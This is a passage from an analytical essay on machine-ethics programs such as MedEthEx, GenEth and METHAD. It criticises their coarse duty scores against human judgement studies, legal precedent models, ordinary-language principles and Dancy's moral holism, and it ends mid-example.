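In MedEthEx, accepting any refusal that isn't fully autonomous scores 1 on autonomy. A decision can fall short for any of the reasons on the Andersons' list of constraints, and each calls for a different response:

| Why the patient refuses | Score for accepting | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A false rumour about the treatment | 1 | Correct information |
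| Lack of money | 1 | Funding or a cheaper treatment |
| Pressure from a relative | 1 | A private conversation |
| Pain | 1 | Pain relief |
| Depression | 1 | Treatment for the depression |

MedEthEx responds to all of these by recommending another attempt to change the patient's mind. That suits a patient who believes a rumour. But a patient who can't afford the treatment may already want it, and argument may not persuade a depressed patient until someone treats the depression.

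The Andersons could reasonably reply that MedEthEx determines only whether to let the matter rest, and that a sensible health worker who reads "try again" will do so in a way that suits the patient. The user has just answered questions about these constraints, so they still know the cause after the program has reduced it to a 1. If the health worker should try again with all five patients, the cell contains no counterexample to a rule with only two verdicts.

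Two cases can have the same scores but call for different actions. Suppose that a medicine would prevent some harm and bring some benefit. One patient refuses it because of a false rumour. Another refuses because she can't afford it, and the health worker has already looked for a charity, a discount or a cheaper drug and found none. The scores are the same, so MedEthEx advises trying again with both. But the health worker should leave the second patient alone, because trying again would mean telling her once more that she ought to take something she can't buy.

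One could object that trying again won't prevent any harm in her case, but Anderson and colleagues gave it full credit even with the religious patient.

When less is at stake, the advice can err in the other direction. Suppose the patient with a virus refuses medicine for his symptoms because he is depressed and thinks he deserves to feel ill, rather than because of false rumours. The scores are the same as in the training case, so MedEthEx still advises the doctor to accept the refusal. A good doctor would do more than accept it, because it is a sign of depression, which is more serious than the virus.

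### Harm: months of life and minor complications

MedEthEx distinguishes only "some" harm from "severe" harm. The patient whose infection will probably kill him is at the severe level, and a patient who would lose the sight in one eye would presumably be there too. The lower level is at least as mixed. Anderson and colleagues put the cancer patient who would die a few months sooner without chemotherapy at the same level as the patient who risked fairly minor complications by refusing an antibiotic.

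Oddly enough, this does no damage to MedEthEx's advice. In its 18 verdicts, "some harm" and "severe harm" never lead to different answers. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to reproduce all 18:

- Is the refusal fully autonomous?
- Would the treatment prevent any harm?
- Would it bring a great benefit?

The health worker accepts if the answer to the first question is yes or the answers to the other two are both no. Otherwise, the health worker tries again. MedEthEx's scale for harm is therefore finer than its principle requires.

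Lumping harms together matters more when a program has to choose between them. Suppose a care robot can reach only one of two residents in time. One will die without help, and the other will break a hip. If both count as severe harm, leaving either resident scores -2, the difference is 0, and the scores don't favor saving the resident who would die. GenEth's test included questions about search and rescue, where people often have to decide whom to reach first.

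### Jumps at the boundaries

Coarse scores ignore large differences within a level and make tiny differences at its edge decisive. Suppose that doctors could measure harm and benefit from 0 to 100. Harm below 10 counts as none, and benefit becomes "great" at 50. Two patients refuse treatment, and neither decision is fully autonomous:

| Patient | Harm the treatment would prevent | Benefit it would bring | Scores for trying again (harm, benefit) | MedEthEx's advice |
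|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 49 | (0, 1) | Accept |
| B | 11 | 0 | (1, 0) | Try again |

The treatment would prevent slightly more harm to B than to A, but it would improve A's life vastly more than B's. Unless a point of harm is worth about 25 points of benefit, the doctor should worry about A, but MedEthEx advises the doctor to pursue B. If A stood to gain one more point of benefit, the advice would flip.

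The advice has to jump somewhere, because the doctor either raises the subject again or doesn't. With a weighted sum of exact measurements, the jump would come where the reasons for and against are balanced, and this point would move if, for example, the patient's decision became more doubtful. With MedEthEx, the boundary for benefit lies wherever "somewhat" turns into "significantly", and it stays there whether the patient is slightly anxious or terrified. Nobody chose that boundary by asking when a benefit becomes large enough to justify another attempt.

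### Subtracting ranks

The levels are also only ranks. Severe harm is worse than some harm, and some harm is worse than none, but the definitions don't imply that the two steps are equally large. Subtracting one score from another treats the steps as equal.

Suppose severe harm scored -4 instead of -2. The levels would stay in the same order, so the new numbers would work just as well as ranks. On the old scale, moving from severe harm to some harm is an improvement of 1, the same as moving from some harm to none. On the new scale, the first move is an improvement of 3 and the second is still an improvement of 1. A principle that sets bounds on differences can distinguish the two moves only on the new scale.

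Subtraction merges combinations of scores that were distinct. On one duty, two actions can have 25 different pairs of scores but only nine differences. With three duties, each list of differences corresponds to about 21 combinations of scores on average.

GenEth, Anderson and Anderson's program, learned the collision clause of its driving rule from the hay bale case, where the two actions score -1 and -2 on collision prevention. A scraped bumper (-1) and no collision (0) also differ by 1, so a clause learned from a choice between two serious crashes also applies to a minor scrape in a car park.

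MedEthEx mostly avoids the problem, because its two actions have opposite scores for harm and benefit and no two of the 18 cases merge. Its clauses only test whether a difference reaches a bound, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well with adjusted bounds. The size of the steps between numbers matters once a program adds the scores for different duties, which is why recoding a single level was enough to make fixed weights possible.

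### Intensity, duration and number of people

Anderson and colleagues wrote that they had "initially combined" intensity, duration and the number of people affected into one level, so they presumably expected to separate them later.

Combining the severity of a harm, its duration and the number of people affected into one score requires a rule for weighing them against each other. Somebody has to decide whether one night of severe pain is worse than a month of mild discomfort, or whether a month of discomfort for ten people is worse than either. The Andersons never wrote down such a rule, so each user has to improvise one. Two ethicists may agree on every fact and still enter different scores, and the scores won't show where they disagreed.

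This is somewhat self-defeating, because the Andersons built their programs so that people, who don't know how to weigh competing considerations, might learn how from agreed cases. Intensity, duration and the number of people affected are already merged into one integer when learning starts, so no set of cases could teach the program how to weigh them against each other. Jeremy, the abandoned utilitarian program, at least had a separate row for each person.

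The scale also cannot go below -2, so a harm severe enough to score -2 with one victim scores the same with a hundred.

### One manager and ten thousand shareholders

Hooker and Kim criticise the Andersons' treatment of numbers from the opposite side. They imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. By testifying falsely against her, the company could send her to prison, satisfy the media and boost its share price. This would harm her autonomy and benefit ten thousand shareholders.

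If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the total benefit is 10,000. Hooker and Kim conclude that the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at -10,001 to avoid endorsing the plan. With only one shareholder, -2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it, and they blame the system's lack of an adequate notion of autonomy.

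It would indeed be absurd to adjust the manager's score like this, but the Andersons' system doesn't require it. Their scores stop at 2, and they don't add up the scores of different people. The shareholders' gain scores at most 2 for benefit, however many shareholders there are. The principle isn't a sum either. Leaving harm aside, as Hooker and Kim do, the scores might be:

| Action | Benefit | Autonomy |
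|---|---|---|
| Testify falsely | 2 | -2 |
| Do not testify | -2 | 2 |

Not testifying is better by 4 on autonomy, which satisfies MedEthEx's first clause regardless of the benefit scores. Testifying satisfies no clause. The result and the manager's score would be the same with a single shareholder whose gain scored 1. Most people would add that the plan is unjust, but MedEthEx has no duty of justice. The objection works against a program that adds up benefits across people, as Jeremy does.

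But the ceiling that protects the manager also gives very different harms the same score. Suppose a patient with a deadly infection wants to go home, and the only way to stop him is to confine him. Letting him go scores -2 for harm whether he will infect one neighbour or ten thousand. It scores 4 higher than confinement on autonomy, so MedEthEx's first clause again applies, and he goes home. Many people who would never sacrifice the manager for the shareholders would confine this patient to prevent an epidemic. A scale that stops at 2 can't be used to decide how many victims would justify confinement, because the scores don't record the number of victims.

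The Andersons designed MedEthEx for treatment refusals that affect only the patient. Hooker and Kim grant that the scheme works in the Andersons' medication example, where a single patient is the only beneficiary. But the MedEthEx team planned to try the learned principle on other dilemmas with the same duties, and many of those would involve more than one person.

### What people say about kidneys

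Invented cases can show that a loss is possible, but evidence about how people judge comes mostly from research on kidney transplants, where patients outnumber kidneys. Researchers describe two hypothetical patients by a few features and ask people which one should get the only kidney. These studies test whether a few numbers and a simple rule can represent a moral judgement, though none of them tests the Andersons' programs.

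Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* For each of three pairs of patients, participants chose who should receive a transplant and explained why. The main patient features were the years of life the transplant would add, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

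Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise departed from simply counting a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, so a difference of 1 mattered between zero and one but not between one and two. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others thought that dependents mattered only if they were young.

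The same number could also stand for different reasons. Some participants took years on the waiting list to mean urgency, others took them to mean suffering already endured, and others a fair place in the queue. Four participants changed opinions they had expressed earlier, and six were unsure of their judgements. Some wanted more information about the patients and thought it might change their decision, as one would expect if a single description covers patients who deserve different treatment.

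Keswani and colleagues conclude that models with fixed weights are hard to justify, and that models which use only the differences between patients leave out information that people rely on. They also doubt that rules would work, because covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of them. These conclusions rest on 20 people making three choices each, and people aren't always right about how they reach their decisions.

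The interviews partly support the Andersons' method. A person who ignores how many dependents a patient has uses a coarser scale than GenEth would. Clauses can express thresholds and make one consideration depend on another. MedEthEx, for example, counts harm only against a doubtful refusal. The clearest problem is that the method relies on differences between scores.

### Do the simple models predict worse?

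A model can misrepresent how people think and still predict what they choose. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that transforms each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, before combining them. They tested it on kidney allocation choices made by groups of 15 and 40 people, using a separate model for each person. It predicted 90% of choices in both groups. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, predicted 90% in the first group and 89% in the second.

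The more elaborate model was better at showing how people decided. For one participant, having any dependents mattered far more than having a second one, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed both patterns but was nearly as accurate, at 76% against 78%. This should worry the Andersons more than a few wrong predictions would, because they want a principle that justifies a machine's behaviour, and a rule does that poorly if it gives the ethicist's answers for reasons the ethicist doesn't hold.

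Decision trees, which only test thresholds, did worse in both groups, at 83% and 79%. The Andersons' clauses also only test thresholds, but they apply them to differences between two options, so these results are weak evidence about the clauses at best.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared a weighted sum with a quadratic model, which adds the square of each feature so that each extra year can count for more or less than the one before. They used four sets of choices, again with a separate model for each person:

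| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, weighted sum | Accuracy, quadratic | People the quadratic model fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
| Donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Driverless cars (Moral Machine) | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 200 |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |

The extra detail clearly helped only with kidneys. For chatbot answers, accuracy rose but the predicted probabilities got worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the other results mainly to overfitting. With about 50 answers from each person, the richer model fitted noise in the data, so the results aren't evidence that people judge donated food more simply than kidneys. They do show that a crude description can be the better choice when examples are scarce, and the Andersons had four or six.

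Some of the kidney questions came up more than once, and people contradicted their own earlier answers 6.9% of the time, so no model of a person could get more than 93.1% of these questions right. The quadratic model, which used five features and their squares with ten weights for each person, got 92.5% right. It captured nearly everything in the answers that was consistent enough to predict.

That is an impressive result for simple models, but it shows little about what the scoring itself loses. The hypothetical patients had only five features. A real patient has a history, a family and a reason for being ill, and these studies left all of that out before anyone made a judgement.

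### Unstable answers and missing patterns

Not all variation within a cell is a loss. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people who judged kidney cases in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six cases came back twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when each patient had several features in their favour. When one person gives two answers to the same description, making the score more detailed can't make it match both. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, or imagined different details each time, but others were probably tired.

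Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a loss that occurs however finely each case is described. People may care about how a rule treats everyone taken together, for example whether it places harm disproportionately on one group. What this concern implies for one case depends on what the rule does in others. Flanigan and Si show that questions about one case at a time can't reveal the strongest concerns of this kind at all, even if the researchers asking the questions suspect that such concerns exist.

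The Andersons' programs learn only from questions about one case at a time. MedEthEx counts a refusal for lack of money as less than fully autonomous, so all else being equal, health workers who follow it will challenge poor patients more often than rich ones. Each challenge might look reasonable to an ethicist, and someone who objected to the pattern could not express that objection by answering questions about single cases.

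### When a few distinctions are enough

The best defence of small integers is that a narrow task may not need more. A program that chooses between two actions only has to divide situations into two groups, so situations with the same scores can differ in other ways as long as they call for the same action. MedEthEx uses only three yes-or-no questions, and when cases with the same answers call for different actions, a health worker who knows why the patient refused can ignore the advice.

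This defence is good for an advisor that deals with one patient at a time. It is weaker for a robot, which may have no information besides the scores, and weaker still when the number of people matters.

It also depends on the patients within each cell deserving the same answer, which the Andersons never checked. Checking would require asking ethicists about several quite different patients with the same scores. Anderson and colleagues used four training cases from four different cells and counted each of the other 14 combinations of scores as a single case, so their results couldn't have revealed a cell whose patients deserve different answers. GenEth can reveal such a cell, but only if an ethicist happens to enter two cases from it with opposite verdicts, as happened in Anderson and Anderson's trial with the reminder system.

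## Would finer scales, more features or ordinary language recover the detail?

If patients with the same scores deserve different answers, the natural remedy is to describe them in more detail. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, the interviewers asked whether any finite set of principles could capture everything that matters in a situation. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that machines will work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, and that each domain has a limited number of relevant features. Michael Anderson doubted that the number of relevant features is infinite, and noted that utilitarians might count only one feature, net good. But he thought "a finer gradation (and hence greater number)" of features may be needed to make moral reasoning clearer.

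He was talking about splitting a feature, for instance dividing harm into pain, disability and death, rather than giving harm more levels. GenEth can make either change when two cases contradict each other, and either would separate some of the patients whom MedEthEx treats as the same.

### Losses that cause no contradiction

GenEth responds only to contradictions between cases that an ethicist has entered. Suppose that 5% of the patients with the same combination of scores deserve the opposite answer from the rest. If an ethicist enters two of these patients at random, the chance of getting one of each kind is under 10%. The ethicist would have to enter 14 to make the chance better than even. For MedEthEx's 18 combinations of scores, that would mean 252 patients, and the Andersons used four.

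Ethicists choose their cases deliberately, so one who suspects that poverty and false rumours call for different advice can enter a patient of each kind. GenEth then helps to repair the loss of detail, but only after the ethicist has noticed it.

Finer scales also make contradictions rarer. If ethicists scored harm from 0 to 100, two cases would hardly ever have identical scores, so GenEth would rarely find a contradiction even if a relevant feature were missing. A program could also look for pairs in which an action is judged right in one case but wrong in another that is at least as favourable to it on every duty. No set of lower bounds can fit both verdicts, but such pairs also become rarer as the number of duties grows.

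### More combinations, the same few cases

If scores run from -k to k, the difference on one duty can take 4k + 1 values. With n duties, there are (4k + 1)^n possible lists of differences.

| Range of scores | Differences per duty | Lists with 3 duties | Lists with 7 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 to 1 | 5 | 125 | 78,125 |
| -2 to 2 | 9 | 729 | 4,782,969 |
| -5 to 5 | 21 | 9,261 | 1,801,088,541 |

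The problem is smaller than these totals suggest. Only 18 of the 729 lists can occur in MedEthEx's dilemma, and the care robot with seven duties has ten yes-or-no perceptions, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. A verdict on one case also applies to every case in which the reasons for the same action are at least as strong.

But each verdict settles a smaller share of the cases as duties are added. If two of the 729 lists are picked at random, the second is at least as favourable as the first on every duty about 17% of the time. With seven duties, this falls to 1.6%. An ethicist who goes from three duties to seven therefore needs far more agreed cases to settle the same share.

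Cases that raters agree on are hard to find, and a finer scale would make them harder. The physicians who marked clinical dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues gave the same mark only 59% of the time when they had three marks to choose from. They would presumably agree less often with eleven.

### What a past case settles in law

Lawyers also have to learn a lot from a few decided cases, and researchers have worked out formally how much one case can settle. These researchers often describe a case by its factors, which are yes-or-no facts that each favour one side. In a trade secret dispute, for example, one factor favouring the defendant is that anyone could discover the secret by taking the product apart.

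John Horty, whose account of reasons Dargasz used for the robot at the bridge, proposed two models of how precedents bind later decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains the simpler one, the result model. Under this model, a new case must be decided the same way as a past case if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won the past one.

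In the reason model, the judge also records a reason, which consists of one or more of the winner's factors that the judge considered enough to outweigh all the loser's factors. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives an example with two factors on each side, π₁ and π₃ for the winner and δ₁ and δ₃ for the loser. The judge's reason is π₁ alone. If a new case has π₁, δ₁ and δ₃ but lacks π₃, either side could win under the result model, because the side that won before now has less in its favour. Under the reason model that side must win again, because a judge has already held that π₁ outweighs δ₁ and δ₃ together.

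MedEthEx could have used such reasons. If the ethicist had recorded harm as the reason for challenging the cancer patient's refusal, the two answers the program had to guess would have followed from a human judgement, without extra levels or features. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) suggests that AI systems could use the reason model to acquire norms, because it might combine the transparency of handwritten rules with learning from examples.

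A factor has no magnitude, whereas a dimension can take many values, and moving along it in one direction always helps the same side. Suppose a company won its case although it had told seven outsiders its secret. If the description contains only the factor "told outsiders", the case also forces a win for a company that told 300. If the description gives the number of outsiders, the case forces a win only for companies that told seven or fewer.

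So a past case described by factors settles more new cases, but it settles some of them wrongly. Describing it by dimensions prevents those mistakes but leaves more cases open. The Andersons' scores are dimensions with very few levels, so using them leads to some wrong answers and leaves some cases open.

Recorded reasons help less with dimensions. A judge who rules that seven outsiders were not too many to tell hasn't said how many would be. When researchers first extended the reason model to dimensions, it settled no more than the result model did, and they have since proposed revised versions.

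Precedents can also conflict, with one past case requiring a win for the plaintiff and another a win for the defendant. A lawyer can then ask which court ranks higher or which decision is more recent. Ethics has no higher court to settle the conflict, so the Andersons have to find a missing feature or withdraw one of the verdicts.

### METHAD: more inputs and values between 0 and 1

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried a much more detailed description. Their program, METHAD, advises whether to carry out a medical intervention. They thought rules like MedEthEx's deal badly with data that isn't clear-cut, and that covering all the factors in real cases would take a very long list of convoluted rules.

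METHAD has 20 inputs. Users enter how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each effect is, and the same for the harm it might do. They can also enter how willing the patient is to take risks and use a slider to record whether the patient would rather live longer or better. They rate the patient's capacity to decide on four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If the patient can't decide, users rate how well any written instructions fit the situation, or how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

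METHAD's extra features recover a good deal of the detail. It takes into account how likely the treatment is to work, which MedEthEx had no separate way to record. It also distinguishes a shorter life from a less pleasant one. But the autonomy questions that Meier and colleagues describe concern capacity, age, written instructions and surrogates. A competent patient who refuses because of a false rumour could therefore look the same as one who refuses because they can't afford the drug.

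The program is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes linked by 54 weighted connections. Each node stands for a named concept, such as beneficence or decisional capacity. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and an S-shaped function turns the total into a new value between 0 and 1. This repeats until the values settle. The final node gives the advice, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

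This example of such a step uses invented numbers and the common function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total. A treatment of great benefit has the value 1 and a weight of 4. A competent refusal has the value 1, and a doubtful one has the value 0.5.

| Weight of a refusal | Competent refusal | Doubtful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | s = 1, value 0.73: treat | s = 2.5, value 0.92: treat |
| -6 | s = -2, value 0.12: do not treat | s = 1, value 0.73: treat |

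With the first weight, the program would treat a competent adult by force. METHAD made a similar mistake with competent patients who refused a very beneficial treatment. Its advice was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 closer to treating them than it should have been. It had been trained on many cases in which a large benefit with few side effects justified treatment, and had not learned that a refusal can override both considerations. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx learned to respect such refusals from the case of one religious patient, because a clause can protect a competent refusal without weighing it against anything.

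A genetic algorithm set the weights by starting with random guesses, combining the best ones and making occasional random changes. Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections. Where the source gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the answer that a hospital ethics committee would most likely give. The researchers split the cases three times, each time using two thirds for training and one third for testing, and trained ten models on each split.

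| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. A gap of that size is expected when a program has to find 54 weights from about 46 cases and altered copies of them. METHAD covers far more of medicine than MedEthEx did, so 75% is a respectable start, but hospitals couldn't rely on advice that differs from the ethicists' in one case out of four.

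Meier and colleagues recognise that 20 inputs may not be enough. They point out that without an input for loss of quality of life, METHAD would learn to recommend an extra year of life even if the patient had to spend it in excruciating pain. The program would give no sign that an input was missing.

### What METHAD's critics add

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so its advice will vary with the user. A finer scale wouldn't change that. They also object that METHAD is biased towards intervention because it counts any output of at least 0.5 as approval, which leaves no neutral midpoint. The missing midpoint can't matter much, since few outputs will be exactly 0.5. Their suggestion that outcomes may get too much influence is more plausible, because METHAD considers good and bad outcomes separately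 but has little room for duties or character.

Coin and Dubljević's own alternative scores the person, the deed and the consequences separately, each from -2 to 2. The Andersons use the same range, but for them 0 means that an action neither satisfies nor violates a duty, while Coin and Dubljević also use it for a person about whom nothing is known. Coin and Dubljević would at first let machines decide only when the three scores are all positive or all negative. This policy is cautious, but it limits machines to the cases in which people least need advice.

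Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, criticise Meier and colleagues for leaving out justice, which Meier and colleagues did because countries disagree about how to distribute medical care fairly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues consider any such program unethical if it ignores justice, since it would operate in a health system that is already unequal. Their verdict seems too harsh for a trial that treated no patients, but they are right that the trial left out the most contested feature. Anyone who needs cases that people agree on will be tempted to drop whatever they disagree about, so a longer list of features may still omit the most important ones.

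Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, doubt that METHAD could ever judge better than an ethics committee. A program that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer. METHAD learns from verdicts that nobody can check in this way. Its training cases are also fairly easy, and a balance that is right for them may be wrong for a hard one, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

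Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training a program on a very large number of judgements by ordinary people about short, simple cases. That would solve the shortage of examples, but such cases leave out much of what makes hospital cases hard, so the program would have to extrapolate from the simple cases to the hard ones.

Most of this debate has taken place without new data. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* covers 44 publications, many of them about METHAD. Only one of the 44 drew on empirical research.

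### COMETH: finding the features afterwards

COMETH, Morlat and colleagues' system for predicting whether people will blame or support an action, avoids one of GenEth's weaknesses. People judge whole scenarios before anyone chooses the features, so they can judge two similar scenarios differently even if no ethicist expected them to.

The program first groups the 50 scenarios about each kind of action by how people responded. About 17 people judged each scenario. If p(r) is the share who gave response r to a new scenario and q(r) is the share in an existing group, the program calculates

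D = Σ p(r) ln(p(r) / q(r))

over the three responses: blame, neutral and support. D is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The scenario joins the closest group if D is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. The program also merges groups that have become nearly identical. The farmer who shoots a stranger near his barn drew 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support. The group he joined has 8%, 33% and 59%, so D is about 0.06. Each kind of action ended up with four to six groups.

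A language model then generates five features for each group. For theft, these 25 yes-or-no features could in principle distinguish 33,554,432 kinds of theft, though people had judged only 50. Many are very specific, such as "toys from peers" and "laptops to sell". They record details that no general scale of harm would include, but a feature that fits one or two scenarios is little help in judging a new theft.

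The headline result, that COMETH matches the majority about twice as often as the language models' direct verdicts do, exaggerates the gain. The figure of 30% for direct verdicts apparently counts replies in the wrong format as failures. Qwen, the largest of the three language models, always used the right format, so it gives a fairer comparison. These are its averages across the prompts:

| Kind of action | Direct verdict | With COMETH |
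|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better than the language model answering directly on three kinds of action and worse on the other three. For lying, it did about as well as random guessing among the three responses. The gains don't all come from better descriptions, because COMETH had learned from the participants' judgements and the language model had not. If most participants supported euthanasia, learning that alone would have improved on the language model's 15%.

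When a scenario's group is already known, the group's most common response matches the majority about 90% of the time. Most of the fall from 90% to 59% therefore happens when the program uses the features to pick a group.

One of Morlat and colleagues' examples, in which a father steals food for his starving children, suggests why. The features marked as present include "from warehouses", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", none of which is in the scenario. Morlat and colleagues say a human would mark the features this way, which is hard to believe. When they used features they had written while creating the scenarios, agreement was high for euthanasia and protest but lower for some other actions. So better features would help, but nobody has a reliable way to get them for every kind of action.

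### Principles in ordinary language

A program that can read a scenario may not need a list of features. One could instruct a language model to accept a refusal that is really the patient's own, and otherwise to try to address whatever stands in the way. A capable model could apply this principle to the woman who can't afford her medicine and suggest looking for money instead of arguing with her. It could respond differently to the depressed patient, even though nobody had listed depression as a feature.

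Such principles can also come from examples. In constitutional AI, a technique developed by the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, and its judgements help to train another model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works in reverse. It starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

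A language model first proposes principles that might explain individual choices. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs of options people chose between, and the program keeps the principles that best match people's choices. This is close to the Andersons' procedure, but it expresses principles as sentences instead of clauses and does not score moral concepts.

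The extracted principles helped most when people's choices went against the language model's preferences. When the model already tended to choose as people did, the list added little. This complicates the test, because a model that makes the right choices with a list might have made some of them without it. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that different lists can reproduce the same choices, so a successful list needn't contain anybody's actual reasons.

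Henneking and Beger (2025) later improved how the method generates and groups principles. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of principles. They found that principles describing good behaviour matched people's preferences better than principles forbidding bad behaviour, but the models they trained followed the prohibitions better.

In the constitution for its language model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, more transparent and harder to manipulate, and that they make violations easier to spot. But it says that rules often don't cover situations that nobody anticipated, and that following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Its example is a rule of always recommending professional help when someone discusses an emotional subject, even in unusual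 cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that a model trained on such a rule might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

Anthropic's constitution generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" with their ordinary meaning, and it doesn't define them by levels or by a theory. This avoids the loss of detail that comes from forcing a concept into five levels, from -2 to 2, but it leaves the concept as vague as it is in ordinary speech.

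### Detail against checkable meaning

Anyone can apply MedEthEx's principle to all 18 cases by hand, and a program can find conflicting clauses by adding their bounds. A principle written in English can only be tested on examples. If a model applies one correctly to 300 randomly chosen descriptions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and the test would be weak evidence of how the model handles patients unlike those described.

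The effect of a rule in ordinary language can also change while its wording stays the same, whereas the clause "autonomy ≥ 3" gives the same result on every computer. A new version of a language model may apply "really the patient's own" differently from the old one, and the hospital might not notice.

Disagreements are also harder to locate when a language model goes straight from a description to a verdict, because there are no separate scores and clauses to check. If the verdict seems wrong, the model may have misread the facts or given them too little weight. Any explanation it offers may not describe how it reached the verdict.

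A fixed vocabulary can also make reviews more consistent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues' own work develops a system to help committees decide who may use genetic data. Applicants describe their projects in the same standard terms, so each request gets an equivalent review. A free description may favour the applicant who writes well, just as a patient who explains a refusal eloquently may get more respect than one who only shakes her head.

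The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary language, because MedEthEx also relies on it. Somebody has to decide how much harm counts as "some harm" before the program's exact calculations can begin.

An advisor can combine firm rules with judgement. Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on judgement but includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants firm rules where mistakes would be so harmful that predictability matters most. A hospital could likewise forbid its advisor from ever recommending forced treatment of a competent adult, though the advisor would still have to decide who is competent. The hospital could let the advisor use its judgement about how to approach a patient who is frightened or poor.

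## Does a moral reason count the same way in every case?

Anderson and Anderson's programs rely on their assumption that an action which does better on a duty is preferable as far as that duty is concerned, and more detail would not change this. Because their clauses set only lower bounds, even GenEth can't learn that the same duty favours an action in one situation and opposes it in another.

### Dancy's holism

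The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that a fact can be a moral reason in one case and no reason in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from you. Normally, having borrowed it gives him a reason to return it to you. But if he discovers that you stole the book from a library, he has no reason at all to return it to you, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to take it to the library.

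An example in his *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) goes further, though it concerns belief rather than action. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

Dancy calls this view holism about reasons, including moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains his vocabulary with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may defeat that reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. An audience that will appreciate the joke enables the reason, and a mood that is too sombre can intensify it. Holists claim only that any reason could change from case to case,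 not that every reason does.

Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. He grants that some principles might turn out to be true, but thinks they would be "cosmic accidents". This inference is weak, because the way humour interacts with offence may itself follow a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Kant arguably treated a person's happiness as a reason only when pursuing it was consistent with the moral law. On that reading, Kant was a holist about happiness who still believed firmly in principles.

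In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity defends a more modest position, weak particularism, on which some considerations, but not all, can count for an action in one case and against it in another. This is still a problem for the Andersons, unless every feature on their lists happens to count the same way in every case.

### A reversal that no scale can record

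Suppose a companion robot in a care home can tell Arthur one of two stories, and the only relevant difference is how much he will enjoy them. On a scale from 0 to 100, his enjoyment would be 70 for the first story and 30 for the second, so the robot should tell the first.

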